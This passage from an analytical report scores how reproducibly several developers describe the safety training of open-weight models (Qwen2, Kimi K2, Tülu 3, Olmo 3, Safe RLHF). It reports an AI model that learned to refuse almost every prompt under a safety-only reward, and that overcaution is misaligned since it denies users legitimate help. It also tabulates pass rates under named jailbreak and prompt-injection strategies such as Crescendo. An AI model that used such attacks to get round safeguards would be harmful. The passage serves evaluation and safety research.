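- the lower of −5 and h if the answer is a refusal;
- h in every other case.

In the spyware example, using invented values of h, instructions with an h of 3 would get −10, a flat refusal with an h of −1 would get −5, and safe advice about the relationship with an h of 1 would keep its 1. The model therefore learns to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and a safe, useful answer to a refusal. This order is not guaranteed, however, because a refusal with an h of −12 would get −12, which is lower than the harmful answer's −10.

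For training, Alibaba took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and generated eight responses to each. It dropped the prompts for which all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. This left about 13,700 samples for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. For testing, it used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the same source, with two judges other than Qwen3Guard. The results without reasoning were:

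| Model | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The hybrid reward avoided this and still made the model much safer. The report doesn't specify whether the refusal rate covers harmful prompts, harmless ones or both, so it's hard to tell how many refusals were mistakes. In the reasoning mode, the hybrid reward lowered the score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9 to 51.2.

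The two judges' results for the original model differed by 17 points. That gap is much larger than the one-point differences between Qwen2 and GPT-4, and Alibaba never named the judge used for that comparison.

An outsider could repeat much of this experiment, because the prompts and classifier are public and the report gives the formulas. They would still have to choose settings such as the learning rate. But the experiment began with a finished Qwen3 model, so it does not show how Alibaba had made that model safe, and it shows even less about Qwen2.

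### Scores for Qwen2

Qwen2 scores 4 out of 15, level with Yi and one point below GLM-4. A more generous scorer might give it a 2 for safety data because the method for creating pairs is clear. Counting the launch post would raise the evaluation score to 2. Qwen3Guard does not affect the artifacts score because Alibaba did not use it to train Qwen2.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1 | The report outlines how principles led to good and bad responses, but omits the principles, the source of the prompts and all amounts |
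| Reward model design | 1 | Alibaba explains how the reward model selected pairs for DPO, but not how it was built or how it treated safety |
| Released artifacts | 1 | Outsiders can download pretrained and chat models in five sizes, but nothing from the safety stages |
| Safety ablations | 0 | The report describes no experiment that varies a safety ingredient |
| Evaluation protocol | 1 | The report has results for three models in four categories, but no prompts, sample size, judge, detailed scoring rule or model settings |

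## Kimi: model-generated safety prompts and rubric-based rewards

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the reports *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) in January 2025 and *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) in July. Moonshot revised the K2 report in February 2026, and the scores below come from the revised version.

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot released the weights of both the pretrained model and the chat model. The code repository for Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) shows no published releases, but this doesn't prove the weights are unavailable, because developers often host them elsewhere.

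An outsider who wants to rebuild K2 also needs the k1.5 report, because Bai and colleagues refer to it for most of their data processing and for their reinforcement learning algorithm. They also used the k1.5 model to write some of the candidate responses for SFT. In k1.5's reinforcement learning, a response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Where a simple rule could not check the answer, a reward model compared it with a known solution. This works for mathematics, but a request for help with fraud has no known solution to compare with, so K2's developers had to add something for safety.

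### How Moonshot produced the safety prompts

Moonshot's staff first wrote seed prompts by hand to cover common risk categories, such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Moonshot then used three language models to turn the seeds into harder prompts. An attack model rewrote a prompt to make an unsafe response more likely, a target model responded, and a judge model used a rubric, a written list of criteria, to label the attack a success or failure.

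A team could copy the outline of this process with far fewer people than Llama 2's process required, because Llama 2's annotators wrote every adversarial prompt. However, the report omits the number of seeds, the number of prompts produced, the full list of categories, the judge's rubric and the names of the three models. The most important omission is the name of the target model. If it was an early version of K2, the prompts would be aimed at K2's weaknesses, and an outsider who used another target would get a different set.

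The report also doesn't explain how Moonshot used the labels. Moonshot may have used them to keep only the prompts that had succeeded against the target model, or it may have used the same judge to score K2's responses during reinforcement learning, or both. The second use would fit the passage's place in a section on checkable rewards.

The report barely covers safety in the earlier training stages. The pretraining section mentions harmful text only as a risk of synthetic data, which could introduce "unintended toxicity". The SFT section describes how Moonshot generated and filtered responses in general but does not mention refusals.

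### Checkable rewards

K2's reinforcement learning combined two kinds of reward. One kind rewarded the model when its response passed a check by a program or a judge, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem or passing tests for code. Moonshot used this kind for safety, along with instruction following and faithfulness to a source text.

For each prompt, the model wrote several responses, and training reduced the average of

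(r − r̄ − τ · log(p_new / p_old))²

where r is a response's reward, r̄ is the average reward of all the responses to that prompt, p_new and p_old are the response's probabilities under the model being trained and the previous version, and τ limits how far the model moves. In words: a response that beats the average for its prompt should become more likely, and one that falls below the average should become less likely.

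Suppose K2 writes four responses to a harmful prompt, and the judge accepts three as safe (1) and rejects one (0). The average is 0.75, so the safe responses are 0.25 above it and the unsafe one is 0.75 below it. If τ were 0.5, the formula would reach zero for a safe response when its probability had grown by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, and for the unsafe response when its probability had shrunk to e^(−1.5), about 22%, of its original value. If all four responses were safe, every r would equal r̄, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. This is a good reason to look for prompts that sometimes draw unsafe responses. Moonshot picked mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty for a similar reason, but the report doesn't say whether it applied the same rule to safety prompts.

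The report doesn't give τ, the number of responses per prompt, the learning rate or the share of safety prompts, so an outsider would have to choose them. It also mentions no penalty for refusing harmless requests. This omission matters because in Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3Guard, a reward for safety alone taught the model to refuse almost everything. K2's second kind of reward favours useful answers, which may have prevented K2 from doing the same.

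### Rubrics applied by the model itself

For creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no answer to check, K2 compared its own responses in pairs and ranked them according to written rubrics. Bai and colleagues call this a self-critique rubric reward and list safety among its aims, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and factuality.

During SFT, Moonshot trained K2 to judge responses, using a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating this judging model, called the critic, with results from the checkable tasks. The idea is that learning to recognise correct mathematics and working code will also make the critic a better judge of essays. The report does not measure how well this carries over to safety.

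The critic used three groups of rubrics. The first two appear in the report's appendix.

| Group | Content | Printed? |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Be clear and relevant; keep a conversation flowing; stay objective and avoid flattery | Yes |
| Prescriptive | Don't open with praise; don't explain why the response is good | Yes, at least in part |
| Human-annotated | Criteria that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction | No |

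The rubrics printed in the appendix mostly cover K2's tone, and none mentions harm, refusals or dangerous requests. If the safety criteria were written down, they must be in the unprinted group or in the separate rubric for judging attacks.

Some of the printed material may work against safety. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics can favour confident answers where caution would be more appropriate, partly because the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging. Neither of the two printed rules does this, so the printed list is probably incomplete. If a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take after drinking, one response might give a single figure, while another adds that this figure is too high for someone with liver disease. The second is safer, but a critic that applied the rubrics strictly might rate the first higher. Meta's raters were trained to look for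 the opposite, and they marked Llama 2-Chat down when it left a disclaimer out of medical advice.

When rewards are based on rubrics, much of the safety policy is in a short text that a developer could print on one page. To reproduce the training, an outsider needs that text rather than thousands of preference labels that are expensive to replace.

| | Reward model trained on pairs | Model that applies rubrics |
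|---|---|---|
| Where the safety policy is | Annotators' guidelines and labels | The rubrics and the judging model's own tendencies |
| What an outsider needs | The pairs, the starting model, the loss and the settings | The rubrics, the judging model, its instructions and whatever taught it to judge |
| Main cost of a substitute | Collecting new human labels | Computing time to run the judge |

The judging model is still essential because two models can apply the same rubric differently. Moonshot could make certain rubrics mandatory, but K2 could weigh the others against its "internal priors", meaning its existing preferences. An outsider with every rubric would therefore still not know how K2 ranked two responses when the rubrics conflicted. The report also doesn't explain how Moonshot converted the rankings into the number r.

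The released chat model may partly fill this gap. If the critic and the chat model shared one set of weights, anyone who downloads K2 also has the final critic and could use it to compare responses. The report describes a "K2 actor" and a "K2 critic", but it is unclear whether these are one model in two roles or two copies that Moonshot trained separately.

Repeating the training would be difficult even with a complete recipe, because storing K2's parameters and gradients takes about 6 terabytes of GPU memory. Most outsiders could only try the method on a smaller model. For those who can fine-tune K2, Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for pretraining, is probably the right optimizer, since Bai and colleagues recommend it.

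### The Promptfoo evaluation

Moonshot tested K2's safety with Promptfoo, a public tool that generates adversarial prompts and analyses the responses. It compared K2 with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. The test used 47 plugins, each of which covers one type of risk, in five categories. Moonshot ran each plugin with unmodified prompts (called Basic) and with several attack strategies. These are the percentages of cases that K2 passed:

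| Category | Plugins | Basic | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 98.04 | 100 | 93.14 | 92.16 | 64.71 |
| Criminal | 11 | 100 | 96.97 | 75.76 | 57.57 | 56.06 |
| Misinformation | 11 | 97.28 | 98.48 | 98.39 | 63.97 | 85.71 |
| Privacy | 5 | 100 | 100 | 88.33 | 76.67 | 96.67 |
| Security | 11 | 77.84 | 82.93 | 87.80 | 43.90 | 68.29 |

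The Kimi K2 report has the most detailed safety table of the five Chinese reports. K2 almost always handled plain requests about crime or hate safely, but did much worse under the two strongest attack strategies. The category names can mislead. "Misinformation" includes endorsing a competitor and agreeing to contracts without supervision, which are more a problem for a company's chatbot than a danger to the public. "Security" includes HarmBench and DoNotAnswer, two public sets of harmful requests that cover much more than security.

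Bai and colleagues highlight K2's result on harmful prompts under iterative jailbreak, where its 92.16% compares with 66.67% to 74.51% for the other models. They add that they had not optimised K2 for particular test scenarios. But this is one of K2's best results out of 25, and the averages across the five categories look different:

| Strategy | K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
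| Basic | 94.6 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Base64 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt injection | 88.7 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 66.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Crescendo | 74.3 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| All five | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen3 has a higher average than K2 under every strategy and did better in 14 of the 25 individual comparisons, with three ties. K2 ranks second overall, slightly ahead of the two DeepSeek models. None of the listed plugins measures false refusals, so some of Qwen3's lead could come from refusing more often in general.

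### How many prompts Moonshot used

Moonshot generated three prompts for each combination of plugin and strategy, or six if the plugin worked in both English and Chinese. The report doesn't give totals, but readers can work out most of them. Eleven criminal plugins with six prompts each make 66, and K2's 56.06% under Crescendo matches 37 out of 66. Similar matches suggest 51 prompts for the harmful category, 63 for misinformation, 30 for privacy and 41 for security. These totals fit 39 of the 40 results for the two strongest strategies. Every plugin should contribute three or six prompts, so the security total should be a multiple of three, but 41 is not. Some cases may have been dropped.

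The same check shows that the stated rule doesn't apply to the whole table. DeepSeek-V3 passed 99.62% of the basic criminal prompts, but one failure in 66 prompts would lower the rate to 98.48%. The reported rate fits 263 passes out of 264, which is four times as many prompts as the rule allows. The report's list of strategies also omits Base64, which appears in the results.

Most differences between two models in a single category mean little because the samples are so small. For example, under iterative jailbreak, K2 passed 38 of the 66 criminal prompts and Qwen3 passed 35. Combining the categories gives firmer evidence. Under Crescendo, Qwen3 passed 202 of 251 prompts and K2 passed 181, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

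### Human review and admitted limitations

People reviewed the results over several rounds, and one reviewer judged all the cases within a test set to keep the standard consistent. That person's judgment could therefore shift all the results in the set, and no second reviewer's labels are available to show by how much. The report omits the number of reviewers, the rule for a pass and how often people overruled the tool.

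Bai and colleagues admit that human review made the results somewhat subjective, and warn that some plugins test the misuse of outside tools and so have limited relevance to a model tested without any. Some prompts also lost their original meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A model can pass such a case because the prompt is no longer harmful, so some pass rates under the complex strategies may be too high.

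### Whether a public tool makes the results repeatable

Anyone can download Promptfoo and K2, select the same plugins and run the test, but the prompts would differ because Promptfoo generates them and Moonshot did not release the ones it used. An outsider can therefore attempt what Pineau and colleagues call a replication, but not a reproduction.

Chance alone could make the two runs differ considerably. Suppose K2's true pass rate on criminal prompts under Crescendo is 56%. The standard error of the difference between two runs of 66 prompts each is

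√(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 66) ≈ 0.086

so a rerun could give anything from about 39% to 73% without either run being wrong. For all 251 prompts together, the range would be about 8 percentage points either way. As with Qwen2's translated prompts, similarities between prompts from the same plugin could widen the range.

The report also doesn't give the version of Promptfoo, the model that generated the prompts, the system prompt, or the amount of randomness in the responses, although it gives some of these settings for its tests of general ability. An outsider would also need their own reviewers. If a rerun gave K2 40% instead of 56%, nobody could tell whether the cause was chance, a newer version of Promptfoo, a stricter reviewer or a mistake by Moonshot.

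Generated prompts have an advantage because a developer can't train a model on them before they exist. Moonshot could have kept this advantage and still published the prompts and responses after the test, with the most dangerous ones removed. Stanford did something similar for its test of Qwen2. Even without that material, Moonshot's test of K2 is easier to approximate than Alibaba's own test of Qwen2, for which the company named neither a tool nor a sample size.

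### No safety ablations

The K2 report contains several careful ablations. In one, Moonshot compared ways of repeating and rephrasing training text, and accuracy on a test of factual questions rose from 23.76% to 28.94%. Others vary the architecture and optimizer. None varies the safety prompts, the judge or the rubrics, so the report does not show which of them made K2 safer. As with Yi, comparing the pretrained and chat models shows only the combined effect of the training in between.

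### Later Kimi models

Moonshot has released new models every few months since K2. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* dates an updated K2 to September 2025, K2.5 to January 2026, K2.6 to April and K3 to July. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) also lists K2 Thinking and K2.7 Code.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that accepts images and video as well as text. Moonshot built it by further pretraining K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The report announces the release of only the finished model, whereas Moonshot also released the pretrained version of K2. Without a pretrained K2.5, outsiders can't separate the effects of the new pretraining from those of the training that followed.

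According to the K2.5 report, Moonshot used a generative reward model, which writes out its judgments, for both text and images. Moonshot organised reinforcement learning by ability, and the report lists knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks (ones in which the model acts through tools), followed by "etc.", which may include safety. Training on images alone raised K2.5's score on a text-only knowledge test from 84.7 to 86.4. Such training could also change the model's refusals, so K2's safety results may not hold for K2.5.

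K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July and left the details of training and evaluation to a technical report. Third-party notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K3*, list the components Moonshot released, each checked against its page on GitHub or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The notes also outline the later training: SFT, then reinforcement learning of nine expert models that differ in subject and reasoning length, then a stage that combines them into one. The outline doesn't assign safety to any of these stages. Safety rules could enter through any of the nine experts, so someone rebuilding K3 would have more places to look for them than with K2.

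The British and American government AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly evaluated K3 before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers K3's ability to perform cyber tasks rather than how Moonshot trained it to refuse them.

### Scores for Kimi K2

K2 scores 7 out of 15, one point below InternLM2 and one above Gemma. Its 2 for safety data is borderline. The report gives no amounts, but K2 scores higher than GLM-4 and Qwen2, which each got a 1, because its report gives the source of the prompts, some of the topics and how Moonshot tested them.

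| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 2 | Moonshot explains how people wrote the seed prompts and how three models expanded and judged them, but gives no amounts, prompts or full list of categories |
| Reward model design | 2 | The report describes the safety label, the critic and the training objective, but omits the safety rubrics, the judge and the way rankings became rewards |
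| Released artifacts | 1 | Outsiders can download the pretrained and chat models, but no safety prompts, safety rubrics or separate critic |
| Safety ablations | 0 | The report describes no experiment that varies a safety ingredient |
| Evaluation protocol | 2 | The tool, plugins, comparison models and prompts per combination are all there, but the generated prompts, the tool's version, the model settings and the rule for a pass are missing |

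## Can public data and open recipes replace the missing details?

Anyone can download a pretrained model and use public data to teach it to refuse harmful requests. A developer could therefore argue that its private recipe matters little, because outsiders can make a model safe without it. Several research groups have published nearly complete safety recipes that can be used to test this argument.

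### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit. Ai2 took Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, did all the later training itself, and released the data, code, settings and a checkpoint from each stage.

The SFT data contain 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) come from three safety datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supply 50,000 direct and adversarial requests, some harmful and some harmless. CoCoNot supplies 10,983, including requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, such as questions with missing information. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated new responses to the WildGuardMix prompts. Ai2 trained the 8-billion-parameter model for two passes over the data, in batches of 128, with a starting learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

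The second stage used a version of DPO that divides each response's score by its length, with β set to 5. For the preference pairs, Ai2 had several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was the chosen response, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer was the rejected one. Harmlessness was not one of the criteria. In a hypothetical case, a refusal that scored 1, 1, 5 and 5 would average 3, while a harmful answer that scored 5, 5, 4 and 4 would average 4.5 and become the chosen response.

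The last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and checkable instructions, such as writing a set number of paragraphs. It included no reward for safety. The safety scores, averaged over six public tests, were highest after SFT at all three sizes:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

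The missing harmlessness criterion may explain the drop after DPO.

Ai2 also ran SFT on the smallest model without the three safety datasets. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its average on the other eleven benchmarks was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so safety training did not measurably reduce the model's other abilities. Lambert and colleagues add that contrasting harmless prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent needless refusals.

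The released code supplies details that even a very detailed report might omit. Ai2 noticed that its training software produced weaker models than other software did, and traced the difference largely to how it averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains a 20-token refusal and a 400-token answer. The refusal gets about 5% of the weight if the software averages over all 420 tokens, but 50% if it averages within each example first. An outsider who copied every published setting but used different software could therefore train a model that learned much more, or much less, from refusals.

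### Olmo 3

Tülu 3 still depends on Meta's pretraining, and Meta has not released the text it used. Ai2 removed this dependence in *Olmo 3* (2025) by pretraining its own models on about 6 trillion tokens. It released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the developers. Ai2 announced another fully open model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026.

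Other researchers have already reused Olmo 3's recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed its SFT and DPO stages, with 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs, and left out only the reinforcement learning. Its data breakdown lists 10,957 CoCoNot examples for SFT and 2,203 for DPO.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) changed the safety data instead. The researchers removed every example based on WildGuardMix from the SFT data, along with every reply that opened with a refusal, and added their own multilingual safety data. They noticed that the new data paired short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" almost only with refusals. This could teach a model to refuse any short request, so they added harmless requests with the same wording. Nobody outside Alibaba could look for a similar flaw in Qwen2's data.

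The released checkpoints show how safety changed during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on two safety benchmarks. Some belong to the Instruct version, made for conversation, and others to the Think version, made for step-by-step reasoning. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
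|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both the Think and Instruct versions, and it had also lowered Tülu 3's safety scores. The Think version was less safe than the Instruct version at each stage, but the two were also trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

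### Safe RLHF

Researchers at Peking University developed Safe RLHF, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, much as Llama 2 does. The reward model scores how helpful a response is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. The language model then learns to maximise, on average,

reward − λ · cost

where λ is the price of harm. PPO-Lagrangian, the reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts λ during training, raising it when responses are too harmful on average. As an invented example, a lock-picking lesson has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the lesson scores 2 and the refusal 0.5. With λ at 2, the lesson scores −1 and the refusal 2. Llama 2's rule instead switches abruptly from one score to the other.

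*Safe RLHF* (2023) lists the settings for three rounds of training. The reward and cost models were each trained for two passes over the data, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a maximum length of 512 tokens. The preference data, the reward and cost models, and the finished language model, Beaver, are public.

The cost model also offers a possible substitute for the auxiliary safety loss that Meta left out of its Llama 2 report. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the cost model's loss as the pairwise loss combined with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. With equal weights, and response a labelled as more harmful than response b, this would be

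loss = −log σ(c_a − c_b) − log σ(s_a · c_a) − log σ(s_b · c_b)

where c is a response's cost and s is 1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The first term ranks the two responses, and the other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Someone rebuilding Llama 2 could try this formula, but would not know whether Meta had used anything similar.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also criticises the design, because the ranking term makes the cost model separate two responses even when both are harmless. If both have a cost of −2, the loss above is 0.95. Moving them to −1 and −3 cuts it to 0.49, although the responses are the same. In the paper's examples, the cost model gives two safe responses scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and classes them as unsafe. Two examples chosen by the developers of a rival method are weak evidence of how often this happens, but anyone can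 download the cost model and measure the error rate.

Some of the evidence that Safe RLHF makes a model safer comes from the same cost model used in training. *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper on an early version of the preference data, reports lower costs on red-team prompts after Safe RLHF training of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Meta's experiments had a similar weakness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reused the released reward model for both training and evaluation, so later work has the same problem, but the reuse also shows that the released files are usable.

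### What a score of 3 looks like

Together, the three recipes provide an example of the highest score on each criterion.

| Criterion | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | Olmo 3's pretraining and fine-tuning data | Count the safety examples, read them and search the pretraining text for harmful material |
| Reward model design | Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, with their losses, settings and preference data | Train both models again and change how they treat harm |
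| Released artifacts | Tülu 3's data, code, reward model and checkpoints from each stage | Rerun SFT or DPO and compare the result with Ai2's checkpoint |
| Safety ablations | Tülu 3 with and without 110,983 safety prompts | Repeat the comparison, or remove one dataset at a time |
| Evaluation protocol | Tülu 3's six public tests, with a named judge, fixed model settings and code | Rerun the tests and compare individual answers |

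Releasing everything also limited the data Ai2 could use. Lambert and colleagues left out ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, because users had shared them without agreeing to their release or use in training. They note that no model in the top 50 on Chatbot Arena in November 2024 had public post-training data, though they do not claim that concerns about consent explain why other developers withhold it.

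### How much safety data a model needs

A small team may need far fewer than 110,983 safety prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models such as LLaMA, the predecessor to Llama 2, to follow instructions. Including a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer. Their scores on standard benchmarks of ability and helpfulness did not fall significantly. But too much safety training made them refuse harmless prompts that looked dangerous, as Meta also found with Llama 2.

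This helps someone who wants a safer model, but it does not reveal what the developers of the seven models did. A 3% share would mean very different amounts of data for each of them:

| Model | SFT examples | 3% of that number |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | Fewer than 10,000 | Fewer than 300 |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | About 830 |
| Qwen2 | More than 500,000 | More than 15,000 |
| InternLM2 | 10 million | 300,000 |

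To apply the finding to InternLM2, an outsider would have to know whether a model needs a certain number of safety examples or a certain share of them in its training data. A few hundred might still be enough if the number matters, but if the share matters, InternLM2 would need a thousand times as many as Yi.

*STAR-1* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning models, with about 1,000 examples. In an experiment, Alibaba also made Qwen3-4B much safer with a fairly small set of public prompts, though the model lost some scientific knowledge in reasoning mode.

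Such a recipe can take more work than the number of examples suggests. Alibaba's experiment depended on Qwen3Guard, which the company had trained on more than a million samples. In Tülu 3, many of the safety responses came from GPT-4o, which had already gone through OpenAI's safety training. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on these responses would train it to refuse requests the way GPT-4o does, rather than by Alibaba's standard for a good refusal.

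The compute required is modest for a small model. SFT took 192 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and DPO took another 80. Many university groups could obtain that much compute, but it would be too little for a model the size of Kimi K2.

### Similar scores can hide different behaviour

Public recipes can match the average safety scores of Chinese open-weight models. In a table published by The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think scores 68.8 for safety and Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size scores 69.0. Lambert and colleagues give a breakdown for Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5, in which higher scores are better:

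| Test | Prompts | Qwen2.5 72B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | 86.3 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 450 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | 93.3 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,210 | 66.0 | 86.2 |
| Average | | 87.0 | 88.3 |

The average scores of Qwen2.5 and Tülu 3 differ by 1.3 points, but Qwen2.5 leads by about 26 points on one set of jailbreak prompts and trails by about 20 on another. A company that replaced Qwen2.5 with Tülu 3 because of the average would get a model with different weaknesses.

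Tülu 3's small lead also depends on tests related to its own training data. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as the training datasets WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Without these two tests, Qwen2.5 leads by 90.8 to 86.2. Ai2 also used all six safety tests while developing Tülu 3. It set aside unseen tests for other skills but none for safety.

Public data for safety training can contain test prompts. Ai2 counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. By this rule, WildGuardMix contained 39.7% of the prompts in the Do-Anything-Now test. Ai2 removed the matches, which made up 1.1% of WildGuardMix, but someone who downloaded the original dataset could train on the test without noticing. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations that supplied some of Gemma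 2's prompts, contained 90.3% of the same test. Google may have filtered these out, but outsiders can't check because its final selection is private.

### Explaining and checking the original model

A model built from public data and open recipes can behave like the original without showing how the developer trained the original. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 74.7 for safety after supervised fine-tuning without its three safety datasets. Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2, although Alibaba and Meta had both included safety in their training. An outsider could not tell from the scores alone which model had no dedicated safety data.

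Researchers can learn more when they have the original data and checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changes the way models use the information they represent internally. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the researchers compared the pretrained model with the final one, but for the open models Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, they could follow the change through each stage.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 2 for examples that might explain how the model expresses confidence. The same approach could help find the examples that taught a model to refuse a particular request. It would not work for Qwen2 or GLM-4, because their safety data is not public.

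DPO made Ai2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 less safe than they had been after SFT. Alibaba also used DPO after SFT for Qwen2. This may have weakened Qwen2's refusals too, or Alibaba's constitution-based pairs may have prevented it. An outsider could run DPO on another model with public data, but determining what happened to Qwen2 would require its own SFT checkpoint, which Alibaba did not release.

Public data can't confirm developers' claims about their own training either. For example, 01.AI claims that its attack prompts made Yi more resistant to misuse. A team could fine-tune Yi's pretrained model with and without WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts and compare how well the two versions resist misuse. A large improvement would make 01.AI's claim more plausible, but it would not show that 01.AI's prompts had the same effect.

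Public tests are more useful than public training data for checking a released model. Ai2 needed only the weights to test Qwen2.5, and anyone can run the same six tests on Yi or InternLM2. The original InternLM2 report has no safety results for its chat models, so the tests would at least provide one.

### Chinese-language risks

Tülu 3's recipe is a poor guide to safety in Chinese because its report lists no safety dataset or safety test specifically for Chinese. Good results in English would not guarantee good results in Chinese, since a model may respond differently to the same request in another language, as Qwen2 did in Alibaba's launch results.

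The categories of harm also differ. WildGuardTest covers 12 named categories, including cyberattacks, defamation and fraud. None is specifically about superstition, which is on Yi's list of concerns, or gambling, which 01.AI tried to filter out of its pretraining text. An outsider who used only Tülu 3's data might therefore miss requests that a Chinese developer considers harmful.

Translation would solve only part of this problem. The templates in *How I Aligned Your Model* could make it cheaper to produce safety data in several languages, but someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse. A Chinese company, its regulators and a foreign research group may disagree, especially on political topics. Qwen3Guard provides one public version of Alibaba's rules, but Alibaba released it more than a year after Qwen2, and the rules may have changed in between.
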